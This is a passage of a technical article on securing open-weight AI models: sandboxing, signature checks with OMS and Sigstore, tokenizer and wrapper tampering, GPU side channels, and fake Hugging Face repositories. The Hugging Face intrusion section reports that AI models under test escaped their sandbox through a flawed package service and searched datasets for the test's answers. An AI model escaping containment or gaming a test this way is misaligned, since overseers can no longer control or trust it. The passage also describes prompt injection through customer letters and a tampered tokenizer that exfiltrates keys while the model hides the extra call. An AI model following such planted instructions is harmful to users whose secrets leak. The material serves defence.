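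1. An employee starts a new virtual machine with internet access but no saved passwords or keys, and downloads one exact revision of the file. A public model usually needs no login. If something attacks the machine during the download, it finds nothing worth taking.
2. Before opening the file, the employee computes its hash and compares it with a known-good value, as llama.cpp's developers advise. A mismatch reveals a damaged or swapped file, though a match is no evidence that the account is honest.
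3. The employee disconnects the virtual machine from the network, opens the file without the graphics processor, reads the chat template and tries the model on invented letters. If the file exploits a bug in llama.cpp, the attacker gains an empty machine that cannot contact anyone.
4. The employee deletes the virtual machine and keeps a copy of the model only if its hash still matches the one from step 2. Any program that the file installed disappears with the machine.
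5. For daily work, the company runs the model in a second sandbox, with read-only weights, no credentials, no outbound network and limits on memory, processor time and disk space.

If the model came as a pickle, the employee would convert it to safetensors in step 3 and should record the new file's hash. The company should not trust the converted file much more than the original, because harmful code in the pickle could have interfered with the conversion. For instance, it could have written a malformed file that exploits the next program to read it. The second sandbox is there partly for this reason.

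Each restriction in that sandbox blocks a different attack. Read-only weights stop a hijacked program from altering the model the company will load tomorrow. An attacker who finds no credentials there cannot use them to log in to the company's cloud account or e-mail. Without an outbound connection, the program can answer requests but cannot send the letters to anyone else. The resource limits stop a faulty or malicious file from freezing the computer. If the program may be hostile, Wang and Zheng recommend setting these limits with Linux's own control groups, because Sandlock's version can miss some unusual ways of using up memory.

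The company should also let only its letter-reading program connect to the model. Tokarev and Itach report that llama.cpp's server requires no password by default and typically accepts requests from any machine that can reach it. An intruder elsewhere in the office network could therefore use the model or exploit a bug in the server.

PyTorch's developers would still object, because the letters are sensitive data and the model is untrusted. Following their advice literally would end the project. The sandbox addresses much of the concern, since a model with no network and no writable files has no easy way to pass a letter to its maker. But the summaries have to leave the sandbox to be useful, and it can't stop them from being wrong or misleading, as they could be. The company could reasonably go ahead if an employee reads each summary before acting on it, but not if another program acts on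 the summaries automatically.

### The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

A company that opens thousands of files from strangers every day cannot have an employee watch each one. Hugging Face's servers process datasets that users upload, and in July 2026 an attacker broke in through this processing. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a malicious dataset exploited two weaknesses to run code on one of the processing machines. One involved the dataset's loading code and the other its configuration, similar to the attacks on model releases.

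The code then gained control of the larger machine running the processing. There it found credentials for Hugging Face's cloud services and used them to enter several internal groups of servers. The attacker reached a limited set of internal datasets. Hugging Face found no sign that anyone had altered public models or datasets, and it checked its published software and found that clean too. It closed both weaknesses, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the credentials and tightened the rules on what its servers may run.

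Fixing the two weaknesses stops this attack, but the next malicious dataset may exploit a different weakness. The processing machine only needed to read one dataset and write the result. If the processing had run in its own virtual machine, without valuable credentials or access to other servers, the same code probably couldn't have reached anything else.

The attackers were AI models that were supposed to be in a sandbox while OpenAI tested their hacking skills. They searched Hugging Face's datasets for the answers to the test. In *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, Forlini (2026) dates the attack to July 9 to 13 and counts about 17,600 actions, most of which failed. Early reports described one agent working over a weekend, but later investigations corrected both points, according to breached.company, a site that covers security breaches.

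OpenAI's sandbox had no general internet access, but the models could reach a service that stores copies of software packages, so that they could install what they needed. The models used a previously undiscovered flaw in that service to reach the internet. The sandbox's isolation therefore depended on the security of that service. gVisor's developers similarly warn that an attacker does not have to break out of a sandbox if a vulnerable service is reachable from inside it.

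### Models that need tools or the network

The company might later want its model to look up a customer's order before summarising a complaint. The model would then need a connection to the order database and a password, both of which the sandbox was meant to withhold.

A sandbox can limit a program to a list of permitted addresses, which Wang and Zheng consider necessary but not sufficient. Many services let anyone open an account, so a program that has a legitimate reason to contact a service may also be able to send stolen data to an attacker's account there. Sandlock can also restrict which pages of a site a program may contact and whether it may send data or only fetch it. However, most web traffic is encrypted, and Sandlock can apply these finer rules to encrypted traffic only if the program accepts a certificate that lets the sandbox read it.

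A sandbox can also let an agent use a password without holding it. In *Tracekit Box* (2026), the agent runs in a microVM that contains only a placeholder for the password. When the agent contacts an approved service, a program on the host replaces the placeholder with the real password. The program blocks the request if the placeholder or the password appears anywhere else in traffic it can read, and it removes the password from any reply. A hijacked agent could not steal the password and use it from another computer, but it could still misuse the password from inside the sandbox. For example, it could ask the order database for every customer's records, unless the database limits the account. The company should therefore give the agent an account that can look up only one order at a time and cannot change anything.

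Wang and Zheng also propose splitting the task. A model is most exposed when it can read private data, communicate with the outside and receive text from strangers at the same time, because a stranger's text, such as a customer's letter, may contain instructions that the model then follows. In the company's case, one sandbox without any network could read the letter and pass on only the order number. An ordinary program would check that it has the right number of digits, and a second sandbox, which never sees the letter, would look up the order. Even a malicious model could then leak at most a few digits per letter. But the method fails if the task cannot be divided this way. For example, an agent that has to read a web page, compare it with a private document and write a reply needs all three abilities in the same step.

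Some sandboxes loosen their rules when a model can use tools. For instance, when the user turns on llamafile's server-side tools, its server can again open outbound connections, though it still cannot write files or start other programs.

### Several customers on one processor

Graphics processors for large models are expensive, so cloud providers sometimes divide one among several customers. Some NVIDIA processors have a feature called Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), which splits the hardware into partitions. *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems* (Martín, Flich and Hernández, 2026) found that MIG isolates programs well, but that Green Contexts, a newer and lighter method, does not isolate their memory. The tests examined whether one program delays another, which might matter in a car or a robot, but not whether one can spy on another.

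*PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) shows that information leaks between MIG partitions on NVIDIA's GH200, which combines a main processor and a graphics processor. The chip counts how often a program on the graphics processor uses data in the main memory, and the driver moves frequently used data closer to the graphics processor. All partitions share the counters and the driver, so one customer's activity can delay the movement of another customer's data, and the second customer can measure the delay.

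The researchers used this to identify which language model a neighbour was running, with an accuracy of around 90% or more, and to estimate the length of the text the model was processing to within about five tokens on average. They also used it to send messages between two cooperating programs in separate partitions at about 8,500 bits per second, with 1.5% of the bits wrong. At that speed, a letter of 3,000 characters takes about three seconds. Malicious code in one partition could therefore pass customers' letters to an accomplice in another, even with the network cut off. The accomplice would have to rent a partition of the same processor, and the attacker would need to run code in the victim's partition. Weights in a data-only file cannot run code unless the program reading them has an exploitable bug.

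NVIDIA told the researchers that it does not regard the leak as a security issue, because the information is coarse and because untrusted customers do not share NVLink, its fast connection between chips. Nazaraliyev and colleagues reply that their attack does not require a shared connection. The information from spying is coarse, since it reveals the type of model and not the text, but cooperating programs can send each other any text.

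A different sandbox would not help much against leaks through hardware. gVisor's developers state that it generally does not protect against them, and virtual machines do not automatically do so either. llama.cpp's developers warn users about such leaks and advise anyone who runs models for several customers to also separate the customers' networks. A customer with sensitive data can rent a whole processor instead of a partition.

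The provider controls the host and could still read the customer's data there. A confidential virtual machine encrypts its memory to prevent this. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran language models on NVIDIA's B200 processors with and without this protection. The protection made the models 1% to 3% slower when the software was well configured, but 30% to 40% slower with standard settings. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in a low figure. They also used virtual machines in both sets of runs, so the results exclude the slowdown from the virtual machine itself. The encryption does not restrict the model, which can read whatever the customer puts in the same virtual machine.

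## Integrity: what a signature over a model's files proves

A sandbox limits the damage a model can do, but it provides no evidence about whether someone altered the files on their way to the user. A signature can provide that evidence. A successful check proves that the holder of a particular private key signed exactly these bytes. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper by the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, treats this as a named author's claim that a model has a particular hash.

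A valid signature shows only that a model's files did not change between signing and checking. Because an insider could change a model before the developer signs it, the Coalition for Secure AI recommends signing as soon as training ends and again at publication. A valid signature also doesn't show that the model is up to date, and it means little if someone has stolen the private key.

### How OMS signs and verifies a model

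OMS puts one signature over a whole release. In *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) explain that the signature sits in a separate file, so publishers do not have to change or repackage their models. Signing takes five steps:

1. The signing program reads every file in the release and computes its hash.
2. It writes the manifest, which lists each file's path and hash.
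3. It signs the manifest with the publisher's private key and stores the manifest and signature together in an "envelope", a small data structure.
4. It adds what a user needs for the check, such as the public key or a certificate. With keyless signing, it also adds details of the entry in the transparency log.
5. It saves all this as one file, called `model.sig` by default, which the publisher uploads beside the model.

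The user's program first checks that the signature on the manifest M is valid for the expected signer's key. It then recomputes the hash H(fᵢ) of each downloaded file fᵢ and compares it with the hash hᵢ listed in M. The check succeeds when the signature is valid and H(fᵢ) = hᵢ for every i.

Suppose a laboratory releases three files, each containing a single word so that anyone can recompute the hashes. The weights file contains "abc", the configuration "test" and the tokenizer "hello". During transfer, someone changes the tokenizer to "Hello". The table gives the first eight characters of each SHA-256 hash.

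| File | Hash in the signed manifest | Hash of the downloaded file | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `model.safetensors` | ba7816bf | ba7816bf | Match |
| `config.json` | 9f86d081 | 9f86d081 | Match |
| `tokenizer.json` | 2cf24dba | 185f8db3 | Mismatch |

One mismatch makes the whole release fail. The attacker could try to hide it by writing 185f8db3 into the manifest. All three files would then match, but the laboratory signed the old manifest, so its signature would not be valid for the new one.

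The attacker could also sign the new manifest with their own key. The signature would be valid but from the wrong signer, and the program will reject it only if the user has specified whose signature to expect. The user can't rely on the public key inside `model.sig` to check who the signer is, because the attacker wrote that file.

The attacker could instead delete `model.sig`. In *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, Kliukovkin (2026) argues that a program must therefore treat a missing signature, or any error during the check, as a failure. A program that only shows a warning and then loads the model does not protect against this attacker.

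Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) demonstrates the check on IBM's Granite 3.2 model. The signed model first passes verification. After its configuration file is deleted, verification fails with the error "Signature mismatch".

If a publisher signs each file separately, an attacker can mix files from different releases. For example, if the publisher fixed a dangerous chat template in March, the attacker could combine the January template with the March weights, and both signatures would be valid. Signing a single manifest prevents this because the manifest records which files belong together.

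The publisher could also pack everything into one block and sign that. Red Hat objects that users would have to download and check the entire block even if they needed only part of it. For example, many repositories offer the same weights in several formats, and a user needs only one. With a hash for each file, users can check just the files they will load, and can hash several at the same time.

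The check also depends on the software that performs it. Sigstore's *Releases*, the change log of the main OMS program, records a serious bug fixed in version 1.0.1. When verification failed, the command-line program also reported that it had passed and exited with the success code. An automated system that relied on the exit code would have accepted an altered model.

### Whether a published hash is enough

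A hash from a trusted source detects an altered file as reliably as a signature does, so a sceptic might ask why a developer should bother with signatures. For a release with many files, the developer can hash the manifest and publish that one short value.

The difficulty is getting the right hash to the user. *Modelstamp* (Dhekne, 2026) tested this with a Python library that saves a model with a manifest. When someone replaced both the model and its unsigned manifest, the library accepted the new pair, because the hash in the new manifest matched the new model.

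Pinning a revision protects the user from later changes by the repository's owner, but whoever controls the hub can still send different files, and the user would not notice unless their program recomputes the hashes. A branch name such as "main" offers even less protection, because the owner can point it to new files at any time.

| Method | What the user needs beforehand | If an attacker controls the hub | When a new version appears |
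|---|---|---|---|
| Hash on the hub's page | Nothing | The attacker can change the hash too | The user reads the new hash |
| Pinned revision | The revision's identifier | The attacker can send other files, unless the user's program recomputes the hashes | The user chooses a new revision |
| Pinned hash | The hash, from a source outside the hub | An altered file fails the check | The user needs another trusted hash |
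| Signature | The signer's key or identity | An altered file fails the check, but an older signed version passes | The same key or identity still works |

The main advantage of a signature over a hash is that the user has to obtain a trusted value only once. Someone who has the laboratory's public key can use it to check later releases, wherever the files come from, whereas each release needs a new trusted hash. Obtaining new hashes is a small burden for a company that uses one model and rarely updates it, so a pinned hash may be all it needs.

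A pinned hash is also stricter than a signature check, because it accepts only one release, while a signature check accepts anything the signer has ever signed. An attacker who controls the storage could serve an old version with a known flaw, or a different model from the same developer, and the signature would still be valid. In Dhekne's tests, the library accepted an older authenticated model in place of the current one. Kliukovkin proposes that users specify the expected model name as well as the signer, and the version where possible.

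A user can combine the two methods by verifying the signature when choosing a release and then pinning the hash of its manifest. The program will accept only that release until someone deliberately changes the pin.

### Which files the signature covers

A signature protects only the files listed in its manifest. Developers who think of the weights as the model may sign only the weights and leave out the small text files that accompany them, but an attacker can do a lot of damage by changing those text files.

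*Tokenizer Tampering* (Divyanshu, 2026) showed this with Phi-4, a language model from Microsoft. In Phi-4's vocabulary, token 3973 stands for `ls`, a command that lists the files in a folder. Divyanshu changed that entry to `rm .env`, which deletes a file where developers often keep passwords. When a user asked the model to list the files, it chose token 3973 as before, but the tokenizer turned it into `rm .env`.

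Another attack changed the entry for the closing square bracket, which ends every list of tool calls the model writes. The new entry added a second tool call before the bracket. Whenever the model used a tool, this second call sent the attacker the machine's environment variables, which can include access keys. The attacker's server replied with an instruction not to mention the second call, and the model followed it.

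Each attack changed one piece of text and none of the weights, so a signature over the weights alone would still have been valid. The method also works on GGUF files, which store the vocabulary in a named field. Further training does not rebuild the vocabulary, so the change would persist in any model developed from the tampered copy. Divyanshu's employer, the security company HiddenLayer, recommends signing the whole package. HiddenLayer has an interest in that advice because it helped develop OMS, but the advice follows from an attack that is easy to repeat.

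The small company's model uses no tools, so nobody could make it delete files this way. But a changed vocabulary could put a wrong word into its summaries wherever a particular token appears. The company's model is a single GGUF file, so one hash covers the weights, the vocabulary and the chat template.

The scripts around a model are another gap. Developers often start from someone else's demo application and copy its settings file and its wrapper, a script that prepares the prompt and formats the model's answer. In *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) hid a marker in a wrapper and put matching codes in the settings file. The wrapper altered the model's answer only if the two matched, so anyone who inspected just one of the files would have found little to worry about. In the main tests, the wrapper added a harmless banner to the answer.

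In tests on 15 models that handle text or images, the change appeared in 90% to 100% of the answers when there was no defence. It still appeared in 73% to 82% when the signature covered the weights or software packages but not the wrapper and settings.

About a fifth of the attacks failed, but partial signing did not stop them. A signature that does not cover the wrapper cannot prevent it from running, and the wrapper's hidden condition worked every time in these tests. Arif and colleagues attribute success rates below 100% to how each task displays, reads or filters the answers. Their setup also required a secret key on the machine running the wrapper, and a real attacker would have to supply that key.

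If the signature covers the wrapper and settings too, a change to either makes the check fail. Arif and colleagues infer this from how signatures work and did not test it separately. The check protects the user only if they require a signature from someone who signed clean files. An attacker who publishes a demo can sign every file in it, including the malicious wrapper. When the weights come from a laboratory and the wrapper from a stranger's tutorial, the laboratory's signature can't cover both.

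Depending on the settings, a signature can also cover less than users assume. Publishers can exclude files when they sign, and the OMS program can record those exclusions in the signature and skip the same files during verification. Users can also choose to ignore any file that is not in the manifest during verification. With that option on, an attacker could add a pickle copy of the weights to a signed release, and an older program that looks for pickle files might load it. IBM is stricter with its signed Granite models. It tells users to check that nobody has added, removed or modified any files other than the bookkeeping files of Git, the system that tracks changes to the repository.

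### Checking before the program opens the file

Any check on a pickle has to come before loading, because malicious code in the file could otherwise alter the program that performs the check. Dhekne's library, Modelstamp, therefore checks the manifest, then the size of the model file, then its hash, and only then lets Python load the model.

Just before loading a model, Modelstamp also compares the software on the machine with a list it made when it saved the model. The same bytes can behave differently under another version of a library, which a hash cannot detect. In 14 tests, Modelstamp reported every change to a relevant package and ignored changes to unrelated ones. By default it only warns about relevant changes, because a newer library is often harmless, but it refuses to load a model whose hash is wrong.

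Modelstamp can authenticate its manifests, but it uses a secret shared by the sender and receiver rather than a public and private key. Anyone who can check a manifest can therefore also forge one, as Dhekne's tests confirmed. This may be acceptable between two departments in one company, but it would not work for a public release, where every user would need the secret.

Hashing takes time because the program has to read every byte. Modelstamp took 0.032 seconds for a 10-mebibyte file (about 10 million bytes) and 3.334 seconds for one a hundred times as large. At that rate, the small company could check its 4 to 5 gigabyte file in about 15 seconds. The test machine had already read each file once and kept it in memory, so a first check from a slow disk could take longer.

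Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, put the time to check a 100-gigabyte model at several minutes on an ordinary processor, which is consistent with Dhekne's rate. The delay matters little to a company that starts its model once a day, but a cloud service that starts new copies whenever demand rises may be tempted to skip the check.

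### Checking while the model downloads

Kliukovkin measured how much of this delay a service can avoid. The study used KServe, a system for running models on Kubernetes, which manages programs across many servers. When KServe starts a new copy of a service, a helper program usually downloads the model from storage and passes it to the program that runs it.

Kubernetes already has tools that check signatures before a service starts. They work for models packaged as container images, because Kubernetes can identify an image by its hash and fetch exactly that one. But most models on KServe are ordinary files in online storage. For these, the tools get only an address, and the helper downloads the files later. Even if a tool checked the files at that address, someone could replace them before the download. Kliukovkin concludes that the helper itself has to do the checking, since it is the only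 part of KServe that handles all the downloaded bytes.

The helper can hash each piece of the model as it arrives, or it can finish the download and then read the whole model again to hash it. Kliukovkin compared both methods with a plain download on a rented Amazon server with 32 gigabytes of memory. The test files were mostly random data and as large as the weights of models with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters. The table gives median times.

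| Method | 14 GB | 140 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Download without hashing | 190.3 s | 2,220.4 s |
| Hashing during the download | 190.4 s | 2,219.8 s |
| Hashing in a separate pass afterwards | 203.6 s | 3,406.8 s |

Hashing during the download added less than 0.1% to the delivery time. Hashing in a separate pass afterwards added 7.0% for the 14-gigabyte file and 53.4%, or nearly 20 minutes, for the 140-gigabyte file. The server could reread the smaller file quickly because it still fitted in memory after the download, but the larger one did not fit, so the server had to read it all back from disk.

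These figures depend on the hardware. The larger file arrived at about 63 megabytes a second, roughly a fifth of the speed at which Dhekne's machine could hash, so the processor had spare capacity. With a much faster network and disk, hashing could become the slowest step and add a noticeable delay. A faster disk would also shorten the separate pass, which ran at close to the disk's maximum speed. Kliukovkin did not measure how long it takes to check the signature itself. That time does not grow with the size of the model, but the check may require contacting an outside service.

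Even so, the result removes the main practical objection to checking large models on ordinary cloud servers. The helper can still hand the model over only after the last byte has arrived and the hash matches. KServe does not yet work this way. Kliukovkin, who wrote some of KServe's delivery code, has proposed the change to its developers, and it was still under review as of the July 2026 study.

### The gap between checking and using a file

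A successful check shows only that the file matched its signature when the program read it. Someone who changes the file between the check and the load can make the program load different bytes. The diffusers flaw with the 0.3-second gap was of this type. A signature does not prevent it if the program checks one copy of a file and later opens another.

NVIDIA describes several ways to tamper with a tokenizer after it has been downloaded. An attacker who already has access to a machine could place a script in the startup folder of Jupyter, a program many data scientists use, that alters the tokenizer before each session. The attacker could also edit a library's cached copy, or change the file while someone builds a container image. A check immediately after the download would miss all of these changes.

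OpenSSF, the open-source security foundation behind OMS, therefore recommends checking a model each time someone uses it, as well as when a publisher uploads it to a hub and when a company chooses it for an application. The Coalition for Secure AI suggests checking just before the program loads the model from disk into memory, which shortens the gap between checking and loading but does not eliminate it.

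Kliukovkin's design also has this kind of gap, because it checks the model only once, when the service starts. Other programs in the same group of containers may be able to write to the model's folder, and if only the main program restarts, it reloads the files without another check. Kliukovkin limits the risk by giving the program that runs the model read-only access, but has to assume that the other programs in the group are trustworthy.

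A program can close the gap on disk by reading the file into memory once, hashing that copy, and loading the model from it. A gap still remains for large models, because the main processor usually hashes the weights and then sends them to the graphics processor. Spoczynski and Melara, who work at Intel, propose hashing the weights on the graphics processor, where the model will run, which should also be faster. But their full design, in which the hardware itself provides evidence of the check, depends on secure connections between processors that were not yet available when they wrote.

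Few companies need to go that far. An attacker who can change files on a company's server at the right moment can often change the checking program too, and a signature on the model doesn't protect against that. Read-only storage, like that in the small company's second sandbox, is a simpler defence.

### When an attacker controls the hub

Signatures are most valuable when the hub itself is compromised. An attacker who controlled a large hub's storage and web pages could defeat every protection that relies on the hub. They could replace a popular model, change the hash on its page and label the new file "Safe". They could also send the altered model to a single company and the original to everyone else, so that comparing hashes in public would not reveal the change.

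A user who already has the developer's public key would still be safe from the altered model. The attacker cannot produce a signature that matches this key, because the developer never gave the private key to the hub. This also protects users who get the files from mirror sites, company caches or memory sticks, since the check does not depend on how the files arrived.

After the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, the company reported no sign that anyone had altered public models. Users of unsigned models largely had to rely on that report, unless they had recorded the files' hashes earlier. Users with a signed model and the developer's key could have checked for themselves.

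The Coalition for Secure AI writes that with signing, the risk of a malicious or compromised distributor altering a model "is completely eliminated". This is true if the user has the correct key, requires a signature and checks every file the program will load. But an attacker who controls the hub can still send an older signed version, unless the user also specifies the version or pins the hash. The attacker can also withhold the model or delete its signature, which would stop a service that requires one from starting. Kliukovkin accepts this outcome, and for most uses a service that refuses to start is better than one that runs an attacker's model.

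Signatures may also fail to protect users who, for convenience, leave verification or signing to the hub. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* says that users can verify a model themselves or trust the hub to verify it and display the result. Users who rely on the hub's display have no protection if the hub is compromised, because the attacker can display a false result. Sigstore also suggests that hubs could sign models that arrive without a signature. If a hub did this with its own key or identity, an attacker who took over the signing system could sign altered models too.

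The small company cannot benefit from this because the account that made its GGUF file does not sign its releases. The company can pin the hash of the file it tested and detect any later change, but without trusting the hub, it cannot check whether the file it first downloaded was the one the account uploaded. If the account began to sign, the company would still have to find out which key was the account's and decide whether to trust the account's owner.

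## Identity: knowing whose signature or account to accept

A valid signature from an unknown signer proves little, because an attacker can sign a malicious release with their own key. Users therefore have to decide in advance whose signature to accept, and they need to get that signer's key or name from somewhere other than the page that offers the model.

### Long-lived keys, company certificates and keyless signing

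Traditionally, a publisher creates one pair of keys and uses it for years. *Establishing Provenance Before Coding* (Schorlemmer, Burmane and colleagues, 2024) explains why this often goes wrong with ordinary software. The publisher has to keep the private key secret without losing it, even as employees come and go. Users have to find the right public key, and many of the servers that distribute public keys offer little assurance about who created each key. PyPI, the main registry of Python packages, supported such signatures for years but dropped them because so few people used them.

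A company certificate makes the user's part easier. The certificate authority that issues it checks the company's identity, so the user needs to know only the company's exact name and which authorities to trust. The publisher must still guard a private key. The certificate typically lasts for years, and according to Sigstore, the publisher has to sign everything again with a new one before the old one expires.

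With keyless signing, the user needs to know which account to expect. The main OMS program supports all three methods.

| Method | What the user must know | What an attacker must steal |
|---|---|---|
| Long-lived key | The publisher's public key | The private key |
| Company certificate | The company's name and a trusted authority | The private key |
| Keyless signing | The account or workflow that signs, and its login provider | Access to the account or workflow |

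### How Sigstore signs a model

"Keyless" is a slightly misleading name, because the method does use a private key, but only for a moment. Suppose a laboratory signs its releases through the account `releases@lab.example`. Sigstore's documentation describes the following steps:

1. The signing program creates a new pair of keys on the laboratory's computer.
2. An employee logs in, and the login provider (the company that runs the account) issues a token, a short signed statement that contains the account's e-mail address. If an automated workflow does the signing, the token identifies the workflow instead.
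3. The program sends the token and the public key to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority. Fulcio checks the token and issues a certificate that ties the key to `releases@lab.example`. Evertrust, a company that sells certificate software, puts the certificate's life at about ten minutes.
4. The program signs the manifest with the private key and then discards the key. Sigstore never receives it.
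5. The program records the signature, the certificate and the hash of what it signed in Rekor, Sigstore's transparency log. Rekor also records the time.

The user's program later checks the signature with the public key in the certificate. It also checks that the certificate came from Fulcio and that Rekor recorded the entry while the certificate was valid. This last check lets the program accept a signature years after its ten-minute certificate expired. Any attacker with an e-mail account could pass all these checks, so the program must also compare the identity in the certificate with the one the user expects.

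In the OMS program, the user types the expected identity and login provider into the verification command. The provider matters because a different one might let a stranger open an account under the laboratory's address.

With keyless signing, the laboratory does not have to guard a key, but its users depend on the login provider and on Sigstore. Sigstore's *Security model* states that Fulcio accepts a valid token from a trusted provider as sufficient proof of identity. Anyone who takes over the laboratory's account or hijacks its signing workflow can therefore sign as the laboratory. Sigstore's *Threat Model* advises publishers to protect every signing account with a second login step, such as a code from a phone.

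### What the transparency log reveals, and to whom

Anyone can read the Rekor log and see which identity signed something, when, and the hash of what it signed. The hash does not reveal the model itself, but the log makes the signer's e-mail address permanently public, so a laboratory may prefer to use a shared address instead of an employee's.

Suppose the laboratory has released four models this year, but the log lists five signatures under its address. The laboratory knows it did not make the fifth, so someone else must have used its account. Outsiders can't tell, because they see only a valid signature from the right account. The log therefore mainly helps the owner of an identity, and only if the owner checks it. Sigstore's *Frequently asked questions* recommends rekor-monitor, a free program that anyone may run, which watches the log for a chosen identity and verifies that nobody has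 rewritten older entries.

An insider who can use the company's account can sign a model, and users' programs will accept it until the company notices the log entry and warns them. Sigstore therefore overstates what the log does when it says that monitoring means a rogue insider "cannot release new models" under the company's signature.

The log is even less help against someone who uses their own account to impersonate a company. If a stranger uploads a fake OpenAI model and signs it as `stranger@mail.example`, the log entry appears under that address, so a monitor that checks for OpenAI's identity won't detect it.

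### Lost keys, stolen accounts and changes of signer

If someone steals a long-lived key, the publisher has to revoke it by telling every user to stop accepting it. That notice has to reach each user's program before it next checks a signature, and a machine without a network connection may never receive it. Sigstore's developers say that revocation "doesn't scale well" for this kind of signing. Schorlemmer and colleagues note that every signature from the stolen key also loses its value, including those made before the theft. Without a trusted record of when each signature was made, a thief can backdate new ones, so users cannot tell the earlier signatures from forgeries.

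Sigstore avoids much of this because it discards each signing key after use, so nobody can steal the key later. Its log also records the time of each signature. If an intruder controlled the laboratory's account from March 3 to March 5, users need to distrust only the signatures from those days.

A fraudulent signature still passes verification after its short-lived certificate expires. The user's program checks only that the certificate was valid at the time of signing, so it will accept an intruder's malicious release even a year later. The laboratory has to publish the hash of that release, and users have to block it. Users who pinned the hash of an earlier release are already safe.

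If a laboratory loses its signing key, it has to start signing with a new one, which users can't distinguish from an attacker's key. In a planned replacement, the laboratory can use the old key to sign an announcement of the new one, but it can't do this once the old key is lost.

A keyless signer has no key to lose, but the signer's identity can change. An employee who signed under a personal address may leave, or another company may buy the laboratory. A program set to accept only the old identity will then reject the next release until someone confirms that the change is genuine. These false alarms take time to resolve, but a program that automatically accepted every new signer would offer no protection. The laboratory can reduce the number of false alarms by signing through a shared account or a workflow.

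### Names, hub accounts and badges

Schorlemmer and colleagues report that few publishers on Hugging Face have signed their releases, so most users have to judge a model by what the hub shows them. Users can't tell who published a model from its name alone, because anyone can call an upload "Qwen2". On Hugging Face, the full name also includes the account, as in `openai/privacy-filter`. Two accounts cannot have the same name at the same time, so the full name identifies the account that offers the model.

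An account's name does not show who owns it. Protect AI's *Unveiling AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* describes organisations on Hugging Face whose names imitate those of well-known companies. An owner can also change an account's name. According to ThreatRoundup, the account that uploaded the fake Llama model in November 2026 came back under a new name five hours later.

A verified-organisation badge is a hub's statement that it has checked who owns an account. It can help users spot an imitator if the hub checked carefully and nobody has broken into the hub. Users can mistake other marks for such a badge. Vertex AI, Google's service for running models in its cloud, shows a green tick beside some Hugging Face models. The tick means that Google has verified that the model can run on the service, not that it has checked who owns the account.

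A cryptographic identity is the key or login tied to a signature. Unlike a name, an account or a badge, it can be checked without trusting the hub, but only if the user knows which identity to expect.

### Abandoned account names

An account name can change hands without its users knowing. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025), a paper from Palo Alto Networks' security research group, Unit 42, found that when an owner deletes a Hugging Face account, anyone can register its name again. An attacker can take the name, upload a malicious model under the old model's name, and wait for programs that still request it.

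If the owner deleted the account, those programs fail with an error until the attacker recreates the model, so their users have some warning. If the owner transferred the model to another account before deleting the old one, users get no warning, because Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one and the programs keep working. Once an attacker registers the old name, the redirect stops and the same requests fetch the attacker's model.

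The researchers tried this on Vertex AI. They looked for models that the service still offered after the owners had deleted their accounts, registered one of the deleted account names, and uploaded a model with code that gave them remote control. When they deployed the model, they gained access to the container running it. The same method worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. They also found thousands of open-source projects that refer to models whose account names anyone could register, including some where a redirect hid the problem.

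The researchers reported the problem to Google in February 2025. Google now scans daily for models whose owners have disappeared and blocks their deployment. This protects Vertex AI's customers, but when the researchers published their findings that September, anyone who fetched a model from Hugging Face by name alone was still at risk.

Even if the original owner had signed the model, a user who checks only that a signature exists would accept the attacker's version, because the attacker can sign it too. A user who expects the original owner's signature would reject it. After a transfer of ownership, that user might also reject the new owner's genuine releases, so they would have to confirm the transfer before accepting the new signer.

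Someone else can also take over an expected identity. If it is an e-mail address at a company that has closed, someone could buy the company's old domain, receive mail at that address and perhaps gain access to the signing account. The user's program would then accept the buyer's signature.

Saraf and Balassiano recommend pinning the revision and also suggest keeping a copy of the model in the company's own storage. Pinning works here without a signature because the attacker's repository does not contain the original revision unless the attacker copies it, in which case the user gets the original files.

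### The fake OpenAI release

In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text. The Hacker News (2026) gives its genuine address as `openai/privacy-filter`. On May 7, the security company HiddenLayer found malware in a repository called `Open-OSS/privacy-filter`. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the attacker had copied almost all of OpenAI's description, including the link to OpenAI's document about the model. The main difference was an instruction to download the repository and run a script.

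The script first ran fake steps for loading and training a model. It then called a function that was named `_verify_checksum_integrity` but instead turned off the check that protects web connections, fetched a command from a public website and ran it in a hidden window. On Windows computers, this installed a program that stole saved passwords, login cookies and cryptocurrency wallets. Users should therefore never verify a release with a script included in it.

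The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's list of trending models, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these numbers almost certainly inflated. Of the accounts that liked the repository, 657 had names that fit one of two patterns of automatically generated names, such as a first name, a last name and three digits. Hugging Face removed the repository after HiddenLayer reported it.

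A user who checked only that a signature existed would have gained nothing here, since the attacker could have signed every file. A user who required OpenAI's signature would have rejected the release, but only if they had learned OpenAI's signing identity from OpenAI's own website and run the check before following the fake page's instructions. The fake page could have named any signer. In this case, following a link from OpenAI's website would have been simpler and sufficient, because it would have led to the account `openai` and not to `Open-OSS`.

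### The Qwen2 impersonation

Pluto Security found a larger campaign that began in September 2026. Antipov (2026), in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму*, a Russian news report on the findings, counts 31 malicious repositories from seven Hugging Face accounts. The repositories were disguised as small test versions of Qwen2, Alibaba's language model. The attacker targeted servers with graphics processors, and the code ran if the server's owner had turned on `trust_remote_code`.

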